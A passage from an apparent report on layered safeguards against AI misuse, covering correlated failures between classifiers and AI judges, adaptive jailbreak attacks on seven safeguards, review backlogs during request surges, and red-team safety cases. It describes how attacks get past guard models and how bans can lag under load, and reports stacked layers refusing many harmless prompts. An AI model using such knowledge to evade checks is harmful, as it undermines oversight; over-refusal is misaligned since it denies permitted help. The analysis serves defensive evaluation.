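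A second layer can still help when its failures are positively correlated with the first layer's. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. At a correlation of 0.3, it stops two-thirds of the requests that get past the first.

Correlations are easy to misread when layers have different leak rates. If one layer leaks 5% and the other 20%, ρ can't exceed 0.46, even when every request that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. In that case the weaker layer adds nothing, but a developer might read 0.46 as meaning that the layers are about half independent.

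The formula also assumes that both layers check the same text. In a real system, an earlier layer can change a later layer's input, for example when Anthropic's classifiers add instructions that steer Claude's answer.

### Some requests are harder than others

Layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers share no code, data or staff. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for systems in which several teams separately write their own versions of a program and the computer takes the majority answer. The same mathematics applies to safeguards.

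Give each request *x* a difficulty θ(x), which is the chance that a layer misses it. Two layers that judge the request separately both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all requests gives:

joint leak rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the layers' average failure rates gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between requests, and it can't be negative. Multiplication is therefore correct only if every request is equally difficult. Otherwise, the result is too low.

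For example, suppose 90% of harmful requests have a 1% chance of getting past each layer, and the other 10% have a 50% chance. Each layer leaks 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9% overall, so multiplication predicts a joint leak rate of 0.35%. The true rate is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, or 2.5%

That is seven times the prediction, so about 500 of 20,000 harmful requests would get through instead of 70. The correlation between the two layers' failures is 0.39, although the layers are connected only by the requests they judge.

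In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the result by treating the first failure as evidence of difficulty. If we don't know what the first layer did, the second has a 5.9% chance of missing a request. If we know the first layer missed it, the request is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that the second also misses it rises to 43%.

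Extra layers of the same kind then help much less than expected. A third would only halve the joint rate, to 1.25%. Getting below 0.1% would take seven layers, rather than the three you would get by multiplying the layers' individual rates. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in one of their illustrations, where a system needed 17 programs, rather than the five expected under independence, to bring its chance of failure below one in a billion. They had to invent the spread of difficulties in that illustration because hardly any data existed.

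Their result also means that a low leak rate doesn't show that the layers are independent, and that independent layers can still be weak. Suppose a trick spreads online and makes every request in a flood the hard kind. The layers are then independent, because all the requests are equally difficult, but a quarter of the requests get past both layers.

### The 27 programs

Real programmers do make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

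Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 tests, given each program's failure rate. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the same mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

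Knight and Leveson doubted that a flaw in the shared specification had caused the common mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's ambiguities and the mistakes were too subtle to blame on it. They also warned that the result came from one fairly small program and might not hold for others.

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the experimenters took the majority answer from groups of three programs, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a developer can't assume that a particular group will match the average.

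### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same requests are hard for every layer. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and considered programs developed by different methods. They showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. In theory, such failures can even be rarer than if the programs failed independently.

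To see how, keep two layers that each leak 5.9%, but change which requests are hard for the second one.

| Requests that are hard for the second layer | Joint leak rate |
|---|---|
| The same 10% that are hard for the first | 2.5% |
| An unrelated 10%, which overlaps with the first only by chance | 0.35% |
| A 10% with no overlap at all | 0.11% |

In the last case the correlation is negative, because a request that is hard for one layer is always easy for the other. The joint leak rate is less than a third of the product of the two layers' individual leak rates, and less than a twentieth of the joint rate when the same requests are hard for both.

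This affects which layers a developer should buy or build. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that the two best programs for detecting network intrusions don't necessarily make the best pair. Three hypothetical classifiers illustrate this, assuming that half of harmful requests concern biology and half hacking.

| Classifier | Biology requests missed | Hacking requests missed | Average missed |
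|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| C | 15% | 1% | 8% |

A and B have the lowest average miss rates, but both are weak on hacking. If misses are independent within each field, A and B together leak 0.46% of requests, while A and C leak 0.12%. A developer who knew only the three averages would probably choose A and B, the worse pair. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. They use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately choosing layers that cover each other's weaknesses.

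### What an adversary changes

The averages above assume a fixed mix of requests, but an adversary can choose what to send. In the first case in the table of hard requests, someone who learns which 10% are hard and sends only those gets past both layers 25% of the time, instead of 2.5%. If the hard requests don't overlap, knowing them helps little, because even the best choice has a 50% chance of getting past one layer and a 1% chance of getting past the other, or 0.5% overall.

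Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example with several servers. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each one, every extra server adds about as much work as the first. But if all the servers run software with the same defect, the attacker only has to find it once, and the extra servers add almost no protection.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that defenders can use probability to reason about deliberate attacks because they don't know what the attacker plans to do. Some security specialists disagree, since such attacks aren't random. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the numbers are hard to estimate, especially for a rare attack by a hostile government, but rough figures can still show which of two designs is better.

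### What the layers of an AI service share

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with the beta factor. Yang defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause also disables the others. If two layers each leak 5% of harmful requests and the beta factor is 10%, common causes alone let 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% through both layers. That is twice the 0.25% total expected if the layers failed independently. If the same causes also defeat a third layer, adding that layer does not reduce the 0.5%.

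One likely shared cause is the AI model. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that safeguards with very different designs often depend on the same model. For example, some filters use the model's estimate of how likely a piece of text is, and probes like the one in Anthropic's production system read its activations. An input that pushes the model away from its safety training may also mislead these safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a hypothesis to test, since safeguards that share a model don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

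Training data is another possible cause. Anthropic generated the examples for its first input and output classifiers from the same written constitution. If a type of request was missing from those examples, neither classifier would have learned to recognise it directly.

A gap in the written policy can lead human reviewers and classifiers to miss the same harmful requests, because reviewers may apply the same rules that the classifiers learned. A reviewer working strictly from the definition behind Anthropic's biology classifier, which covers known weapons, might also have let the research on new toxins through. But policy gaps don't always affect every layer. Anthropic's summarisation system caught some harmful activity that its instructions hadn't mentioned.

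If several layers rely on one vendor, an outage or a faulty update can affect them all on the same day. The customer may not notice an update. In Yang's tests, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of one model than requested, and for most of those batches the only trace was a field in the record of each call. If a classifier and an automated reviewer had both relied on that model, both would have changed at the same time.

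A logging fault could likewise disable human review, stateful monitoring and many bans at once without affecting any classifier.

OpenAI's decision to train Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers should remove some shared causes of failure, but some requests will still be harder to catch than others. When two layers miss the same requests, the overlap alone doesn't show whether the layers share a flaw or the requests are simply hard. Using a different vendor for one layer might fix a shared flaw, but hard requests need a layer that is good at catching those requests in particular.

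### Can high volume be a common cause?

Littlewood and Strigini mention traffic as another shared influence. When a network is busy, two intrusion detectors on it both have more to process, so both may get worse at the same time. Something similar could happen in an AI service if a surge in requests overloads the computers that run two of its classifiers. If both classifiers fail open, meaning they let requests pass when they can't check them, harmful requests get past both.

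High volume could also weaken layers that share no computers. A surge of flags creates a backlog for human reviewers, which delays bans. People whose accounts stay open can make more attempts, which produce more flags and lengthen the backlog. Managers then have a reason to raise the score at which a classifier flags a request, which would let more harmful requests through.

The first part of this loop could have a large effect at the invented service. Suppose a user sends 100 harmful requests a day, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking. If a reviewer closes the account after 20 minutes, the user has sent one or two requests and almost certainly received no harmful answers. If the case waits a week, as it would after three days of the surge, the user sends 700 requests and, on average, gets 14 answers and adds 686 flags to the queue.

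The next table shows two layers, bans and a classifier, over nine quiet days and one surge day. The ban layer leaks a request if the account behind it is still open. All the figures are assumptions, and the two layers leak independently within each kind of day.

| | Each quiet day | Surge day |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted harmful requests | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share from accounts that are still open | 20% | 90% |
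| Share of those that the classifier misses | 2% | 4% |
| Requests that get past both layers | 4 | 720 |

Over the ten days, 756 of 29,000 attempts succeed, or 2.6%. A developer who averaged each layer's leak rate over the ten days would get 27% for bans and 2.2% for the classifier. Multiplying these gives 0.6%, or about 170 successes. The estimate is too low because both layers are weakest on the same day, and most of the requests arrive that day. Recording results separately for heavy and light traffic, as Littlewood and Strigini advise, would expose both problems.

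The loop isn't inevitable. Extra attempts barely lengthen the queue if reviewers assess whole accounts, and delayed bans matter less when the surge comes from unconnected people or from someone with spare accounts. The last step is the easiest to prevent. If a developer uses one threshold for blocking a request and a higher one for sending it to a reviewer, managers can shorten the queue without letting more requests through.

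Companies have responded to this pressure in different ways. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook decided not to make its live-video classifiers more sensitive, which supports the claim that review capacity can influence where a company sets its thresholds. But YouTube's safeguards became stricter when it skipped human review during the same surge of uploads.

These examples support individual steps of the loop, but the loop as a whole is still a hypothesis. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the effect of traffic only in theory and do not measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven automated safeguards with no review queue, and Yang had no data on the human reviewers who would receive escalated cases, so neither study can show whether a backlog weakens the other layers.

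## How independent are the layers that have been measured?

Yang's study and Alotaibi and Ahmed's study each tested several automated safeguards on the same material and counted how often the safeguards missed the same things. Yang used written examples, with nobody trying to beat the safeguards, while Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the ones they tested.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang tested five layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 examples, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer is a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four are general-purpose AI models used as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus).

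Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. In the figures below, a miss means that a layer allowed a harmful action or only warned about it.

| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

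Multiplying the miss rates of two layers predicts their combined miss rate well for the rules and a judge, but poorly for two judges. Haiku and Opus missed the same 29 of the 560 actions, when about six shared misses would be expected if their errors were independent.

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent layers would produce the same joint rate, if each missed as much as the stack's average layer:

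equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, the count is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent judge would.

Two layers whose misses overlap completely count as one layer if their miss rates are equal, but as more than one if the rates differ. For example, if one layer misses 5% and the other 50%, they count as 1.6 layers even with complete overlap, so that count would be no evidence of independence. Yang therefore reports the minimum, which is the count under complete overlap, alongside each count.

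The next table uses stricter scoring, which also counts a miss when a layer sends a harmful action to a person.

| Stack | Harmful actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Count if misses overlapped completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and any one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
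| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On this scoring, the rules combined with any single judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together. The last row is very uncertain because it is based on two misses.

Yang also measured what another layer adds to each possible trio of judges. Each trio missed 19 to 32 actions. The rules caught 17 to 28 of those, while the remaining judge caught 0 to 13.

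A layer's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how many harmful actions it would catch that other layers missed. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any trio had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each trio missed.

### How far to trust the rule layer

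Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. Before collecting most of the final verdicts, Yang decided to count a pair as independent if a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met this standard, mostly because joint misses were too rare to give a precise estimate. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with anything from a threefold fall in the odds to a tenfold rise.

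The rules also had an advantage on most of the examples, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three sets that Yang used and patched them after seeing where they failed on another. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions on those two sets and 53% on the third, which covers cloud services and similar infrastructure.

Yang then tested the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about midway between independence and complete overlap. That was still less than the overlap between pairs of judges, but the miss rates no longer multiplied almost perfectly, as they had in the main test.

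By contrast, the overlap between judges appeared again when Yang repeated the test with different versions of the same models. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, but any two judges still counted as only 1.20 to 1.37 layers under strict scoring.

### Does sending an action to a person count as stopping it?

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person for review, while the other judges each sent between 2 and 17. Yang's conclusions about GPT-5.5 therefore depend heavily on how the test scores a request for review.

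| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and those of a Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions it catches that three Claude judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

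Yang calls these five reversed conclusions, but "reversed" is too strong for some of them, since finding six of twelve comparisons significant already points the same way as finding all twelve significant. The first row does change dramatically, with GPT-5.5 by far the most accurate judge under one scoring and an ordinary one under the other.

The scoring also changes which stack looks best. If review counts as a catch, the four judges together missed five actions, fewer than the rules combined with any of the Claude judges did.

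Whether review should count as a catch depends on what happens to the action next. If the system holds the action until a reviewer decides, it has stopped the harm for now, but it also delays harmless actions in the same queue. If the action goes ahead after a time limit, review counts as a catch only when a reviewer gets to it before then.

At the invented service, reviewers check every flag on a normal day but only 29% of flags during the surge. If unreviewed actions went ahead and reviewers never made mistakes, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would rise from 1.4% to about 7.4% in the surge, with no change in the model or the actions. A layer that often flags actions for review is therefore more exposed to high volume than one that allows or blocks them without review.

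### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies did not clearly make them more independent in Yang's tests. In the main test, pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge did slightly better than pairs of Claude judges, but the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older, poorly documented collection, which might explain the difference. Yang therefore added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With strict scoring, pairing the DeepSeek judge with any of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than pairing two Claude models.

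Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem with nine models from seven families, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

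effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With *k* = 9 models, the effective number of independent models is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the nine models had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes.

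One layer is usually enough to block a request, so a stack of safeguards fails only if every layer is wrong. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. By Yang's formula, that makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers, although a developer would pay for all nine. Nine judges would still be much better than one at catching harmful requests.

Kohli's task differs from detecting misuse, although the correlation is close to what Yang found between judges (a median of 0.43 with strict scoring). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On one set of results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from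 the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

That 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used as a correlation between safeguards. How well a stack works depends on how often both are wrong at once. Two classifiers that both wrongly call a request harmless always agree, however rarely that happens.

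Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy when measuring how similar models are, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If that trend continues, upgrading every layer to the best available model would lower each layer's leak rate but make the layers less independent.

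Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. This could matter when one AI model drafts a review decision and another checks it, because the checker may share the drafter's mistakes. The study used answers to exam questions, so the effect on misuse review is a guess.

### Seven safeguards under attack

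Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a more varied stack of seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Two are statistical filters on the prompt, and two are probes that read the model's activations. The other three are a guard model that classifies prompts and replies, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that answers several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

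An automated attacker tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests and adapted to each safeguard it faced. The researchers ran the experiment three times and used another model to grade the answers. They argue that the question of whether these layers fail together combines three separate quantities.

Leaving out the guard model, attacks on different safeguards for Vicuna tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, but not detectably more than repeated attacks on the model with no safeguards. When each safeguard was attacked separately, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two attacks on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.620 between their successes. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise.

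The likely reason is that the model complies with some requests more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation between pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the scoring and on which other layers are used to measure difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and could attribute only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall to it on the main dataset.

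These percentages measure different things, so a developer shouldn't average them. A large share attributed to difficulty also doesn't mean the layers are independent, because difficulty can let the same request past two safeguards.

A real stack gives the same prompt to all its layers, so the researchers ran each safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which their attacks had produced. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both returned the model's output unchanged, so the correlation isn't evidence of a shared flaw. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

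Counting blocked prompts can also overstate a safeguard's effect. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Detecting this overlap requires a comparison with the unprotected model.

Finally, the researchers attacked whole stacks and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate attacks on each layer. The prediction counted a request as a leak only if it had got past every layer individually.

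| Stack | Predicted leak rate | Actual leak rate | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama-2, all seven layers | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Both stacks without the guard model leaked significantly more than predicted, as did all four pairs of layers tested on Vicuna. None of those pairs leaked less than its stronger layer alone. The comparisons with all seven layers are uninformative because so few attacks succeeded.

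Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but random variation between runs may explain much of it. The attack doesn't succeed on the same requests every time, so requiring success in several separate runs removes some requests by chance. With no safeguards, one run on Vicuna succeeded on 74% of requests. Given the correlation of 0.620, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The predicted success rate for two layers that do nothing would therefore be about seven points too low, and the gaps for the four real pairs were seven to nine points. Under either explanation, a developer who combined the separate results this way would overestimate how much the stack blocks.

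The evidence for interaction between layers is much stronger on harmless requests. Tested separately, the seven layers refused a combined 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer refused, with the same result in all three runs. The guard model alone had a leak rate of 3.0% and refused 26% of harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers changed the leak rate by less than the test could reliably detect, but more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts.

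### One strong layer, two attacks

The guard model looked like the only safeguard worth keeping until Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated attack, which worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. These are the leak rates on Vicuna:

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Added instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |
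| Majority of altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Two filters and two probes | 72% to 75% | 21% to 24% |

The second attack was less effective than the first against everything except the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of its attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard seems to have contributed little. The added instruction was useless against the first attack but was the strongest layer against the second, so removing it because of the first result would have been a mistake.

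A layer's leak rate and its correlation with other layers therefore both depend on who is attacking. A single correlation for a pair of safeguards is not very useful unless it is reported with the attack and the model.

Grading errors don't seem to explain the main results. A researcher relabelled 618 answers, mostly ones on which the grading model had been inconsistent or declined to judge, and found more harmful answers than the graders had. With those labels, the baseline correlation fell slightly, to 0.594, and only pairs of safeguards that included the guard model exceeded it.

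This kind of measurement works best on weak safeguards. Under the first attack, the guard model failed so rarely that its low correlations with other layers, between 0.01 and 0.11, are little evidence of independence. Today's strongest layers would be even harder to study. If two independent classifiers each miss 0.5% of harmful requests, a test would need about 40,000 harmful requests to produce one joint miss on average.

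### What mixing mechanisms can achieve

The best-supported design lesson is to combine layers that work in different ways before adding more of the same kind. Adding Yang's rules helped more than adding a fourth judge, and judges from several companies still made many of the same mistakes. Anthropic's production system follows this principle by combining a probe with a separate classifier.

But a different mechanism helps only if it catches enough. As an illustration, take a judge that leaks 5% and add one more layer:

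| Added layer | Joint leak rate |
|---|---|
| A second judge that also leaks 5%, where the pair counts as 1.3 layers | 2.0% |
| Independent rules that leak 13% | 0.7% |
| Independent rules that leak 53% | 2.7% |

The rules beat the second judge if they leak less than about 41%. Yang's rules leaked well under that on the kinds of action their developers had prepared for, but not on the cloud examples. Rules would probably do even worse in a chatbot, because people can ask a chemistry question in countless ways, whereas a command that deletes a database has to contain certain words.

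Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had at least four different mechanisms, but most of the layers did almost nothing against the first attack. One filter stopped every prompt from an older, simpler attack and none from the adaptive one. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Mixing mechanisms may therefore help more against many ordinary requests from unconnected people than against one persistent actor or a crowd that has copied that actor's method.

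Neither study tested rate limits, bans or human reviewers under load. These layers differ from a classifier far more than one AI judge differs from another, so they might complement it well. A rate limit, for example, works the same whether or not the classifier interprets the request correctly. Reviewers are a more doubtful case because they depend on software to flag a request before they can recognise something that a model would miss.

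Layers that work differently also tend to produce different false positives. Yang's rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges wrongly flagged at most one of those 17. At the invented service, the safeguards produce 5,000 false flags a day, and a new layer with the same false positive rate but no overlap would raise that to 10,000. If every flag went to a reviewer, the 60 reviewers, who can examine 7,200 items a day, would be overloaded even without a surge. The service could let the new layer block requests without sending each one for review, but people whose requests it wrongly blocked would then have to rely on appeals.

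## How can a developer test whether the layers will hold?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and a list of leak rates doesn't settle that. In February 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published principles for making the decision, and no later edition seems to have appeared by April 2026. They recommend five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and who might try to get past them.
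2. List the safeguards, including any that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, and involve outside organisations.
4. Plan regular retests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

These steps allow a developer to test its safeguards under high volume but don't require it. Under the first step, a developer could demand that its safeguards still work when harmful requests rise twentyfold. The examples of evidence the institute gives don't include a test under heavy traffic, but the institute doesn't present them as a complete list.

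### From red-teaming to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and colleagues at the institute and elsewhere, works through the process for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in this paper is meant to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

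Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would need to ask to cause the harm. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unguarded model's. The result is a curve for each red-teamer that plots the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

A curve of answers obtained over time shows how an attack progressed, which a leak rate doesn't. If someone gets no answers for 60 hours and then gets all of them in an afternoon, they have probably found a universal jailbreak. Slow, steady progress suggests that each request needs its own trick.

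Clymer and colleagues make the test easier for the red team than real misuse would be, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas someone with a real project needs particular answers in a particular order. They can search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and they are paid more if they succeed. They hold no shares in the company, since owning shares would give them a reason to fail.

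The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, the system doesn't ban red-teamers, but it tells them when it would have and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, if someone spends 40 hours fulfilling 20 requests, would have been banned six times, and needs five hours to replace an account, the total is 40 + 6 × 5 = 70 hours.

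The next step, the uplift model, turns this effort into risk. It calculates the expected harm per year as:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer does the calculation with and without the assistant, and the difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

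Safeguards reduce the uplift by making everything take longer. Suppose a project needs *r* answers, a person with an unguarded model would make *Q* requests a day, and getting past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) days in total. Then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A person gets as far in *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with the guarded model as in *r*/*Q* days with the unguarded one. The table below uses invented figures for ten attempts a year and assumes that the safeguards double the time a project takes. Someone who gives up after six months then gets only as far as they would have in three months with the unguarded model.

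| When the person gives up | Attempts a year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 6 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| After 6 months | 3 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| After 12 months | 1 | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The assistant adds 0.48 successes a year without safeguards and 0.08 with them. Most of the reduction comes from people who give up early, so the estimate depends heavily on how patient the experts think such people are. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally more useful than having no model.

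The developer keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues check whether that is soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because people need time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days, which they leave for future work.

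### Would the argument survive a flood?

In the uplift model, high volume means a larger *a*, the number of attempts. If attempts rose tenfold in the example and every safeguard worked as well as before, the guarded assistant would add 0.8 successes a year instead of 0.08. That is more than the unguarded assistant adds at normal volume.

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. In their simulation, they also assume that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people try. But a working jailbreak is one of the most likely causes of a surge. If it disabled the safeguards and tripled the number of attempts, the assistant would eventually add 1.44 successes a year, and the risk would probably cross the limit in less than three months. A developer could allow for this by choosing a pessimistic value for *a*. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the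 uplift model's assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious.

Adding the effort of dealing with bans to the effort of getting past classifiers is harder to defend under load. There are good reasons to test the two separately. AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. But the sum is right only if real bans arrive as promptly as the test assumes. At the invented service, where a reviewer decides what to do about each flagged account, a ban that normally takes 20 minutes could take a week after three days of the surge. The red-teamer in the example might then finish before any of the six bans took effect, so getting past the safeguards would have taken 40 hours of effort instead of 70.

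Suspensions in the safety case appear to be automatic, so a backlog would mainly delay the human reviewers who examine the worst incidents and report people to the police. Clymer and colleagues don't say how many reviewers the developer has or how quickly they work.

A related problem is that the red team attacks a stand-in for the deployed safeguards. The estimate is cautious only if the stand-in is no stronger than the deployed safeguards. A stand-in with its own computers and an empty review queue could easily be stronger than the deployed safeguards are on a busy day.

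The safety case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to organised groups like those that Anthropic accused of copying Claude. That limit is reasonable for one safety case, but it doesn't rule out floods of requests, because $30,000 would buy 1,500 accounts at $20 each on a service without strict identity checks. The hypothetical developer makes this harder by requiring a login such as login.gov, the US government's identity service. A novice could also be using the service during a surge that other people cause, which would cost the novice nothing.

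### Sending a flood through the whole stack

A load test sends heavy traffic through a system to find where it slows down or fails. Developers could test safeguards the same way, including the human reviewers.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, includes many of the necessary controls. It is meant for organisations that run teams of AI agents and doesn't cover misuse of public chatbots, but it addresses the same shortage of human review, since agents can produce work faster than people can check it. It recommends testing the assembled system, because agents that are safe individually can fail when combined. It also recommends breaking parts of the system on purpose, for example by delaying a reply or taking a service offline, to see whether the rest contains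 the fault or makes it worse.

The invented service's developer could replay an ordinary day's 10 million requests together with 20,000 harmful ones written for the test. It would run the test on an isolated copy of the service to avoid affecting real customers, and would keep the usual number of reviewers. One run could spread the harmful requests over thousands of unconnected accounts, another could send them all from one account, and a third could add decoys.

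The developer would then compare the leak rate with the rate from a quiet run. If it stays at 2%, about 400 harmful requests get through. If 800 get through, the load has weakened at least one layer, because chance alone wouldn't double the total. The developer should be able to identify which one from logs of each layer's decisions. Both runs need the same kinds of harmful requests, or the developer can't tell the effect of volume from the effect of harder requests.

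### Measuring what reviewers miss

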